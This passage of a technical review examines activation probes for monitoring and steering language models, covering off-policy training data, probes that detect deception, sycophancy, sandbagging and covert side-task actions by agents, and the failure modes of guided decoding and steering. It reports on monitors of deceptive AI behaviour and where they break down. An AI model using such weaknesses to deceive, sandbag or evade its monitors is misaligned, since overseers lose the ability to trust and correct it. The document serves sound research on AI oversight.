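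A model's hidden states also differ between its own text and another model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped hidden states by the surprise of the latest token and by the entropy of the next prediction, and the group averages formed ordered curves. They then kept the same model and chat format but replaced the assistant's turns with text from a small Qwen model. The curves for the model's own text and for the Qwen text lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

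A linear probe for uncertainty trained on another author's text could therefore miss uncertainty in the model's own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test such a probe, and they studied surprise and entropy rather than truth, so the size of the problem for a truthfulness probe is unknown.

Some models can also identify text that they did not write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting passages that contradicted a model's stable preferences, for instance between independent and blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their type, and never labeled its own text as inserted. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it moved away from the inserted position in 49% of cases, often without identifying the insertion. A model may therefore continue a transcript differently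 if the beginning was scripted than if it wrote the whole transcript itself.

Models' ability to tell whether they wrote a text came partly from formatting artifacts. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had left hidden tags in the assistant's messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models identified the text as not their own. A probe can pick up such tags just as easily.

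If the model wrote all the true statements in a training set and a script supplied all the false ones, a probe can separate them by detecting who wrote each statement rather than whether it is true. That probe would be useless on text written entirely by the model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a large dataset of honest and deceptive transcripts by adding comparable responses from other sources wherever it includes responses that a model wrote itself.

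### Different authors and different subjects

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) trained linear and attention-based probes for eight behaviours. The training responses came from the monitored model or from other models, and a model gave some of them under an instruction or incentive to show the behaviour. The effect of the source varied greatly and was largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response, such as deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It was smaller for behaviours visible in the response's form.

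A likely reason is that the text alone shows whether something is a list, whoever wrote it, but not whether a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for Australia's capital, is a mistake or a lie. A model's hidden states when it reads a scripted lie may differ from those it has when it tells one.

Spontaneous deception and sandbagging are too rare to provide good test data, so Kirch and colleagues tested probes for them indirectly. For other behaviours, probes that succeeded on responses given under an incentive also tended to succeed on the model's ordinary responses. The deception and sandbagging probes did poorly on responses given under an incentive, so the team predicted that these probes may fail in real monitoring.

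Changing the domain (the subject or type of conversation) reduced probe performance even more than changing the author, and deception probes lost the most. When ideal training data wasn't available, text by others from the right domain was a better choice than the model's own text from the wrong domain.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, provide figures for a similar comparison. Their non-linear probes read the prompt and the written reasoning of seven models and predicted whether the final response would be harmful. One training set placed messages from existing datasets in a template that asked whether they were harmful. Another used the messages alone, and a third used the model's own reasoning, with labels for the responses it actually gave. These are the average AUROCs over the seven models, for probes that read only the last token and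 for probes that combined all tokens by averages or maxima:

| Training text | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Messages alone | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that templates are nearly as good as the model's own text. That is about right for probes that combine tokens, but for the last token the difference is 0.15. A controller that acts during generation often has, or uses, only the latest hidden state. The comparison also changes both the source of the text and what the labels describe, because only the third training set has labels for the model's own behaviour.

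Changing the dataset lowered the scores far more. The template probes with maxima averaged 0.92 on test data from the collection they were trained on and 0.66 on Aegis, another collection of harmful and harmless conversations. The probes for the two Gemma models scored 0.31 and 0.46 on Aegis, so they ranked harmful cases below harmless ones more often than not. Without those two models, the average on Aegis was still only 0.77.

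How much worse a probe performs on unfamiliar kinds of text depends on the concept it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds within the same concept. On real conversations, the AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for replies that follow the user's instruction. The last concept covers failures with little in common, such as refusing a harmless request and contradicting a document the user supplied, so learning to detect one gives little help with the others.

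Checkervarty also measured how many examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. The concept and the test data accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in this number. The language model that wrote the examples, the model being probed and the detail of the writing prompt together accounted for less than 10%. However, none of the four models that wrote examples was also probed. The result therefore shows that it matters little which other model writes the examples, but not how much examples written by the probed model itself would help.

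### What the labels stand for

A probe can reproduce its training labels without detecting the property they are meant to mark. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. On two collections of malicious requests from outside those datasets, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected only 29% and 42% of the requests. A probe for the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on a different set of malicious requests, detected less than 1% of either collection. Simple classifiers that counted short sequences of words, without using a language model, were in most cases more than 95% accurate on the original datasets.

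The team tested what the probes had learned by making the requests harmless but keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The smaller Llama model's probe still classed 79% of one such collection as malicious, but this fell to 4% when the team rephrased the same requests. Probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

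These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, and the two unfamiliar collections contain only malicious requests. Some of the drop could come from a shift in all the scores, with the ranking of malicious requests above benign ones partly intact. A controller that uses the same threshold would still make the same errors.

Correctness labels can mislead in the same way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that ten visible features of an answer predicted its correctness on new data at least as well as hidden-state probes did. They also found that labels from rough rules can create an apparent signal that persists on new data. For example, if a rule marks an answer as correct whenever it contains a reference phrase, longer answers will pass more often, and a probe can score well by estimating length. Steering with that probe might then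 make answers longer without making them more accurate.

One task in the study rules out such cues. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and judges whether a proposed end position is correct, and every wrong position is the correct answer to another list. A classifier given only the proposed position had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Hidden-state probes reached 0.70 for short lists and 0.58 for long ones, far below the 0.96 reached by a probe that predicted whether logical conclusions were valid.

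A probe may give too little weight to the general property even when the hidden states encode it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* examines deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the directions with the largest weights seemed to encode surface features of the training dataset. Probes restricted to a few well-chosen principal components did almost as well on unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. A language model was then used to choose the components, by reading the texts with extreme values on each one and judging whether they expressed deception in general. Its choices closed 78% of the gap to the best possible choice for reports on insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

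A text can also contain a behaviour without making the model ready to produce it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests steering in three chat models on four families of tasks. With the intervention held fixed, changing the hidden states used to build the steering signal substantially changed the success rate. The best states came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the target behaviour. Whether the behaviour appeared in the source text did not explain the results. A probe trained at the end of finished answers learns what a lie looks like afterwards, but a controller needs to detect the lie before the model chooses the decisive token.

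Steering might also work better with text from the model's own training data, but the evidence is ambiguous. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) built steering directions for Tülu-3-8B from examples in its fine-tuning data. Safety examples from that data steered Tülu more strongly than external datasets did. But they also worked better on the control model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the quality of the examples may matter more than whether the model had seen them in training.

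### Where text by others was enough

Off-policy probes, which are trained on text that the probed model didn't write, can work very well on the model's own output. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, and most of the models they probed wrote none of them. They tested the probes on tool-using agents, including some agents that had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. In two collections of test environments, the best probes detected the side-task actions with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions.

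The size and variety of the training data helped, since performance rose as the team added examples. The way they read the hidden states probably helped too. After each tool call, their software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and a one-word reply. The probe reads only the tokens of this exchange. The final score is the difference between its scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", so anything in the context that shifts both scores equally cancels out. Most of the training data consists of scripted follow-ups of the same type, so the words the probe reads change little between training and use.

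*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for invented names, dates and citations. A language model with web search labelled these errors, and one model's labelled responses could be used to train effective probes for other models. The type of text again mattered more than which model wrote it. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers performed much worse on long ones.

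In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the probed model reads source passages, a question and a finished response from any other model, and the probe estimates whether the passages support the response. The probed model writes none of this text in training or in use, so a switch from other authors' text to its own can't cause errors.

In the main tests of all three studies, the probe only monitors the text. None of them shows how well a probe scores text that its own earlier decisions have altered.

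### When one error leads to the next

Suppose a probe makes a wrong decision on 1% of its training states, and a response requires 100 decisions. If the probe only monitors text similar to its training data, it will make one error on average. When the probe is used to control the model, an error can change the next hidden state, so the next decision may be on a state unlike any in the training data.

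Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem for systems that learn to imitate an expert, such as a human driver. Let ε be the learner's error rate on situations that arise when the expert is in control, and T the number of decisions. If each step costs at most 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

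T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 100, so the guarantee does not rule out failure at every step. The bound describes the worst case, but errors can multiply even in simple systems. Ross and colleagues give a formula for an example in which each output serves as the input for the next:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula applies to a system that must repeat one bit by copying its previous output, with probability ε of a copying error at each step. After one error, every output is wrong until a second error reverses the first. Over T = 100 outputs with ε = 0.01, the expected number of wrong outputs is 28.7. If the system always received the correct previous bit, the expected number would be 1.

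The guarantee improves if the learner has an error rate of ε on the situations that its own decisions produce. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

where u is the largest additional cost that one wrong decision can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake costs only the step on which it occurs, u is 1 and the bound is 1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 5. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again 100.

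Models have difficulty recovering from errors in text because they cannot take back a token by themselves. Once "Sydney" is in the answer, every later hidden state can draw on it. Software that deletes tokens can reverse some of these errors, which may be why deleting and regenerating tokens mattered so much in Cheng and colleagues' method.

Even when a learner trains only on the expert's data, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow linearly with T rather than quadratically. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this for a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss, provided that the expert's choices are deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the learner can represent the expert's policy. A small probe combined with a fixed steering rule almost certainly cannot represent a perfect controller, so this result gives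 little assurance about probes. The quadratic bound does not predict how probes will perform either, because a probe's error has no effect if it leaves the decision unchanged, and many texts would still be acceptable after a few steering mistakes.

### Retraining on text from the controlled model

Ross and colleagues' remedy is the algorithm *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's behaviour. It then acts for itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. In early rounds the expert can also make some of the decisions, so that a weak learner does not spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

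A corresponding procedure for a probe that controls a language model would be:

1. Generate text with the current controller running, and save the hidden states the probe reads.
2. Have an independent judge, such as a person or a language model with access to reliable sources, label the text.
3. Train the probe on the new examples together with all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat with the new probe in control.

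The states should be saved before the push at the current token, because the push raises the probe's score regardless of the text. They will still contain the effects of pushes at earlier tokens, which the probe has to handle in use. The judge has to be independent because a probe that labelled its own data would mark as true the false statements it already overrates.

This procedure is an analogy, and no published study seems to have tested the full loop with a probe that controls generation. The nearest test, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), trained language models instead of a probe. It used a larger model as the expert for two programming agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Within each task, the expert and the learner took turns at random, and the expert's share of turns fell over time. The expert supplied the action for the learner to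 imitate on every turn, including those the learner took.

The two agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. These rates were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the best alternative, which also trained on the learner's own attempts. Fine-tuning on the expert's attempts alone did worse than that alternative. The results support training on situations that the learner creates, although part of the advantage probably came from the expert's help during the attempts.

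Ross and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to probes because it relies on an expert who supplies the right action, and a judge supplies only a label. Retraining can make the probe a better detector on controlled text, but it does not show which change to the activations would improve that text.

An unfinished sentence also has no clear label. "The capital of Australia is often thought to be Sydney" can continue into a correct answer or a false one, and the controller affects the chance of each. A label for the eventual answer therefore depends on the policy that completes the text, so labels from an earlier round may not fit the new controller.

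The judge's errors are another limitation. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method on texts where they had planted factual errors. The method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names, dates and other entities as unsupported. If such mistakes follow a pattern, the probe can learn it, and further rounds with the same judge will reinforce it.

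## Why can choosing tokens or continuations by a probe's score go wrong?

Guided decoding doesn't edit the hidden states, so it avoids the artificial states that steering creates. The score can still mislead, because it is computed before the text is finished, and because picking the highest score favours texts that the probe overrates.

Many of the experiments below use a separate scoring model instead of a probe on the generating model's hidden states, but the mathematics of selecting by score is the same for both.

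### Multiplying probabilities by a classifier's estimate

Let p(v) be the model's probability for the next token v, and let c(v) be a classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished text will have the desired property if v comes next. A common rule for the new probabilities is

p′(v) = p(v)c(v) / Σ p(u)c(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The capital of Australia is":

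| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's estimate | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.818 |
| "often" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.057 |

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If the estimates are right, p′(v) is the probability of v given that the finished answer is true, and the sum of the products, 0.44, is the model's ordinary chance of giving a true answer. The rule adds log c(v) to log p(v), so it is the scoring rule log p(v) + β·s(v) from the first section, with β = 1 and s(v) = log c(v).

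An early relative of this method, Plug and Play Language Models (2019), is closer to steering because it changes hidden states during generation by following a classifier's gradient. FUDGE, introduced by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein in 2021, leaves the hidden states alone and applies the multiplication rule with a classifier that judges the text so far. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) instead multiplies the probabilities of the most likely tokens by e^(βρ), where ρ is a reward between 0 and 1. Its scoring model was a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the method produced less toxic continuations than any other method tested, including several that retrained the writing model. Generation took 3.4 times as much computation with GPT-2 Large, but only 3% more with a 65-billion-parameter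 model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides guided decoding into two main kinds, one guided by classifiers and the other by heuristics.

### What the score of an unfinished text should estimate

The rule needs an estimate of how the text will end. The exact quantity is the value function:

V(partial text) = E[r(finished text)]

Here r is the final score, such as 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the average is over the completions that a given policy would write.

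The value of the partial answer "The capital of Australia is often thought to be Sydney" is 0.8 if the model goes on to correct the misconception 80% of the time, and 0.3 if it does so only 30% of the time. A classifier trained on finished answers instead estimates how the text would rate if it ended there. It may give these words a low score because they mostly occurred in false answers in its training data.

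*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that if exact values replace c(v), the multiplication rule produces each finished text with a probability proportional to p(text)·r(text). If r is always 0 or 1, the result is the model's ordinary output with the unacceptable texts removed.

Exact values usually can't be computed, because the number of possible completions grows exponentially with their length. A researcher can estimate them by letting the model complete many partial texts, scoring the results and training a network to predict those scores. Deng and Raffel used less compute by giving every partial text in their data the label of the finished text, with more weight on longer partial texts. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average label of all training texts that begin the same way. The trained network therefore approximates a value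 function for the people who wrote those texts, not for the model being controlled, which makes this a form of off-policy training.

### Partial texts can receive arbitrary scores

Researchers often train a scoring model on pairs of finished texts, one of which people preferred. The loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained only on the scores of complete texts may assign any score to a partial text. They write a text's score as the sum of the rewards for its tokens. The loss depends only on this sum, and many different sets of token rewards have the same sum.

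For example, a four-token answer with a total score of 2 could have token rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2 or of 5, −5, 1 and 1, and the training loss would be the same. After each of the first three tokens, the partial text scores 0, 0 and 0 in the first case and 5, 0 and 1 in the second. If all answers follow the first pattern, guidance has no effect until the last token. Under the second, it strongly favours the opening token for no good reason.

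The theorem shows that training on finished texts leaves the partial scores undetermined. They may still be useful in practice, since a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores. A linear probe has even less freedom, because the weights learned from the ends of answers also determine its scores everywhere else. But nothing in the training pushes those other scores towards the right values.

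Rashid and colleagues also compared a scoring model with human judgement on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut three quarters of the pairs short and asked two people which partial summary looked more promising. The model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of the full pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of those cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. Chance agreement would be 50%. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after removing ties.

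Their remedy is to train on partial texts directly. If people preferred one finished text to another, the method assumes that the first i tokens of the preferred text are also better than the first i tokens of the other, for every i. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two partial scores then gives the probability that a text with the first beginning beats a text with the second in the preference data. The experiments used three tasks. A separate scoring model rated the results, and the table gives the average ratings:

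| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Guidance trained on full texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Guidance trained on partial texts | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 finished texts | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Guidance from a model trained only on full texts still beat no guidance, so its partial scores contained useful information. Training on partial texts improved the ratings further, although the difference in dialogue was not statistically significant. In two of the three tasks, both kinds of guidance were rated far below generating ten complete answers and keeping the best (best-of-10). GPT-4, as a separate judge, also preferred the best-of-10 answers in those two tasks.

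The 2024 paper also shows that its own remedy has limits. The scores for each length of text imply a different target policy, so the generated text does not follow any single one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a counterexample in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. The best answer begins with A and beats an answer that begins with B. The B answer beats two poor answers that also begin with A. A has therefore won only one of three comparisons and gets a lower score than B, even though the best answer starts with A.

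The 2025 paper raises a similar objection to the value function. Suppose that after A the model writes an answer worth either 6 or −6, with equal probability, and that after B it always writes one worth 4. The value function averages over the possible answers, giving 0 for A and 4 for B, so guidance picks B and can no longer reach the answer worth 6. The paper therefore proposes scoring a partial text by its best possible completion, which gives 6 for A and 4 for B.

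Whether B is a mistake depends on how the rest of the text is generated. If the model completes it on its own, B is better because it yields 4 on average instead of 0. A is better only if a controller can reliably find the better branch later. If a weak probe guides those later choices, the best possible completion is too optimistic an estimate of the result.

### Selection favours overrated candidates

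Even an unbiased score becomes biased for the candidates that win. Let each candidate's score be its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, the highest of N scores averages m√(σ_q² + σ_e²). On average, the share of this score that comes from true quality is σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²), so the winner's expected quality is

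m·σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With σ_q = σ_e = 1 and 16 candidates, m is 1.77. The winner's score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A perfect selector would reach an average quality of 1.77. Selecting by the noisy score still helps, but the winner's score is, on average, twice its actual quality.

| Candidates | True quality with a perfect score | True quality with the noisy score |
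|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

Choosing from about 100 candidates with the noisy score works only as well as choosing from 16 with a perfect score. Yet the noisy score would do respectably in an offline test, separating above-average from below-average candidates with an AUROC of 0.83.

More candidates always help in this model, because large errors are as rare as large differences in quality. Real errors can follow a different pattern. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a phrase that gets the highest possible score whatever the quality of the text. The chance that such a candidate is present and gets selected is 15% with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. If these texts are bad, adding candidates makes the result worse.

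Increasing the weight of the score has an effect similar to adding candidates. Rashid and colleagues tested this in their summarisation task by varying the weight, β, with ten candidate tokens at each step. The average rating rose from about 0 at β = 0.5 to 3.88 at β = 1.5 and β = 2, then fell to 2.65 at β = 2.5. With five candidates the rating also peaked at β = 2, but with 15 it was still rising at β = 2.5.

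### How small errors accumulate over a long text

Guided decoding selects at every token, so errors from different steps can combine. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. A text is acceptable if it contains no c. The correct method would produce all acceptable texts equally often. Suppose the estimated value is right after a b or a c, but 5% too high after an a.

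At each step, a becomes 1.05 times as likely as b. After 100 steps, a text made only of a's is 1.05^100, or about 131, times as likely as one made only of b's. Most texts are much less affected than these two extremes. A 100-letter text contains 51.2 a's on average instead of 50, and the distribution still overlaps with the correct one by about 90%. For 10,000 letters, the overlap falls to about 22%.

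Their second example involves a delay instead of a bias. The estimate is the correct value for the text as it was one token earlier, so it is the same for every candidate token. Guidance therefore has no effect, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two. A truthfulness probe could have this fault if its score dropped only at the token after "Sydney". It would detect the error reliably, but too late to affect the choice of "Sydney".

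Errors do not accumulate if the estimates are *consistent*, which means that the value of each partial text equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the three-token example, the value before the choice would have to be 0.44. The multiplication rule then changes the probability of each token by the factor

V(text with the token) / V(text before it)

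When these factors are multiplied along the whole text, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only the first and last values remain. Training a probe by regression does not guarantee this, because it treats each partial text separately.

This may explain a result in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared two ways of estimating values with small GPT-2 models. One trained a network to predict the final score. The other compared the probabilities that a model assigned to a text before and after fine-tuning on preferences, which gives consistent values by construction. The trained network had little effect when used to reweight single tokens, but it clearly helped when used to rank chunks of five tokens. The probability comparison worked well for reweighting tokens in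 a task that called for positive film reviews, but brought smaller gains when used to rank chunks.

Noise could also explain the weakness on single tokens. The next token usually changes the value only slightly, but the error in the score may be as large as it is for a longer chunk. By the formula above, the noisy score achieves a fraction σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_e²) of the gain from a perfect one. This is 71% when quality and error vary equally, but only 20% when quality varies a fifth as much as the error. Longer chunks differ more in quality, so a score with the same error ranks them better.

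Combining the token and chunk estimates gave the best results. On a benchmark of general instructions, a judge preferred a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's 26.5% of the time with the combination, up from 19.5%.

### Greedy search, beam search and backtracking

A program can also keep the highest-scoring text at each step instead of sampling. *Greedy search* keeps one partial text, and *beam search* keeps a fixed number of them. Rohatgi and colleagues show that both can fail even when every value is exact.

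In a version of their example, the model writes 20 digits, picking 0 or 1 at random each time. A text that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A run of ten zeros has a probability of 1/1,024, so starting with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half that of starting with 1. Beam search therefore discards every text that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, unless it keeps more than 512 texts at once, and it ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the exact values finds a text with a reward of 1 about a third of the time. This is the same problem as in the choice between A and B, because the value function averages over random completions, while the search selects later digits by their value. In other cases beam search does better than sampling.

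To deal with wrong estimates, Rohatgi and colleagues let the software delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, either appends a token or removes the last one, choosing at random with these weights:

- appending v: p(v)·V(text with v)
- deleting the last token: V(text)

Suppose the text ends in "Sydney" and a probe has estimated its value at 0.6, but the estimates after the possible next tokens average only 0.1. The weights for deleting and continuing are 0.6 and 0.1, so the software deletes "Sydney" with 86% probability. Even when an estimate comes too late to prevent a choice, the software can use it to reverse that choice.

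If all estimates are within a constant factor of the true values, and VGB can score finished texts exactly, it gets as close to the correct distribution as the user wants. Errors in the intermediate estimates no longer accumulate, but they do slow the process. Even with consistent estimates, VGB is slow because it is as likely to delete a token as to add one, so the length of the text rises and falls. For a text of T tokens, the basic guarantee requires on the order of T³ steps, which a refinement reduces to T². With T = 100, that is still around 10,000 steps, before constant factors, compared with 100 for ordinary generation. In the experiments, VGB stopped as soon as a text was complete, which saved time.

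In one of those experiments, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and a small network, similar to a probe, estimated the value of each partial test case from the model's hidden states. Both VGB and the ordinary multiplication rule could check whether a finished test case was valid, so the experiment compared how closely their valid test cases matched the correct distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70 (standard error 8), and the ordinary rule's was 92 (standard error 7). The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object in their test cases or in how many test cases were distinct.

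The advantage was clearer when a small language model had to continue strings of balanced brackets from unusual beginnings. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with many settings of two methods that choose among blocks of tokens, using about the same number of model calls. None of these settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

A value estimate can also be accurate offline and still fail as a guide. Researchers normally measure its error on the model's ordinary output. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the average relative error on that output is at most 2^(−T/2) for texts of T tokens, less than one part in a trillion when T is 100, yet no method that relies on the estimates can find the right texts. All of the right texts have a beginning that the model hardly ever writes. The estimates can be useless after that beginning with little effect on the average, but guidance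 steers the model toward it.

### Probes that choose the next step

Choosing among finished answers avoids the problem of partial texts, but a probe may then add little to simpler signals. In Kirin's test, described in the first section, a probe and a set of simple features chose correct answers almost equally often. A probe can also score unfinished answers if it is trained to predict later outcomes. Jao and Lampinen (2026) found in *Value Probes* that a linear probe trained this way can guide a search successfully.

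In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested a probe of this kind on mathematics problems. The model, usually a Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, pauses during its solution and writes several questions about it. A small non-linear probe reads the final-layer hidden state before and after each question and predicts the share of completions that will reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the software selects the question with the highest prediction. A second copy of the model answers it, and the first copy rewrites the current step with that answer in its context.

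The probe's predictions were fairly accurate, with a Brier score between 0.12 and 0.16. This score is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual outcomes, so 0 is perfect, and always predicting 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome gives 0.25. The interventions still achieved almost nothing on average. The table compares three ways to decide when to intervene. The version without the probe's threshold covers only one of the three sets of problems, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

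| When the software intervened | Share of solutions affected | Of these, wrong beforehand | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probe score at steps that a separate grading model also rated poorly | 14.0% | 51.4% | +0.22 |
| Low probe score, checked at fixed intervals | 29.4% | 29.7% | −1.31 |
| Always | 98.7% | 21.1% | −0.35 |

In the most selective version, every group of wrong solutions improved, by 6 to 19 percentage points. But almost half of the interventions were on problems that the model had been solving correctly. In the 135 cases where all five earlier attempts were right, accuracy fell by 14 points. The 19-point improvement came from only 28 cases, where the model had been consistently wrong.

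Better detection would therefore have helped only a little, because most of the wrong solutions stayed wrong after the intervention. The probe used predicted results to rank questions that the model had written, so it couldn't help when none of those questions would lead to a correction.

### Following the gradient of a value function

A value function can also guide edits to the hidden states instead of selecting tokens. RE-Control, which Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small network V on a language model's hidden states and output logits. The training target is a separate reward model's score at the last token of a response, and V's own output for the next state at every earlier token. Over many responses, V learns to predict the final score from partial text, so the method does not rely on a classifier of finished responses.

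During generation, the software adds a correction u to the state s at each token and improves it repeatedly:

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

The gradient ∇V points in the direction that raises the estimated value fastest, and α sets the step size. For a linear probe, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so the procedure would reduce to steering along the probe direction. With a non-linear network, the gradient's direction can differ from state to state.

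Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, reproduced RE-Control and added two terms to its training. One increases the difference between the values of preferred and rejected responses. The other keeps the values of the model's own responses close to those of preferred ones, to discourage extreme values. They tested both methods on questions from Reddit and on dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour, with 100 gradient steps per token. Language models then judged how often the result was better than a response that people had preferred. The table gives these win rates in per cent, with a fine-tuned version of each model for comparison:

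| Data and model | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.3 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 71.8 |
| Reddit, Vicuna 7B | GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| Reddit, Hermes 8B | Llama 3.3 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 83.5 |
| Reddit, Hermes 8B | GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Dialogue, Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.3 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| Dialogue, Vicuna 7B | GPT-5.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
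| Dialogue, Hermes 8B | Llama 3.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Dialogue, Hermes 8B | GPT-5.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL's advantage is consistent but mostly small. The one large gain, 6.7 points, shrinks to 0.2 when GPT-5.1 is the judge. The comparison doesn't include the unsteered models, so we can't tell from it how much either method improves on ordinary generation. For Hermes on the dialogue data, picking the best of several ordinary responses had win rates of 85.3% and 72.1% with the same two judges, slightly below Pref-CTRL's.

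Gradient steps are also a form of selection. They search a continuous space of hidden states for a high score, and they can exploit the value function's errors as easily as they find real improvements. Ashrafi and colleagues found signs of this when they trained with the first extra term alone. Vicuna's win rate on the dialogue data fell below that of RE-Control with all three judges, which they attribute to over-optimisation. They also varied the size and number of the gradient steps. The average reward peaked at α = 0.5 and 100 steps, and fell when they went further. They measured this reward with the same model that had supplied the training scores, so past the peak, increasing the value function's estimate no longer raised even the score that the function had learned to predict.

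## What happened when probe directions were used to steer models?

In several trials, researchers measured both how well a probe detected a property and how the model behaved when they steered it with a fixed direction. Steering often changed a model's tone but seldom made its answers more accurate.

### The first comparisons

In 2023, Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues introduced *inference-time intervention*, which uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in a Llama model, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. They then selected the heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out answers, and shifted only those heads' outputs while the model generated text. On Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

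The probes were less useful for choosing the direction of the push, since the mean difference steered better than their weights.

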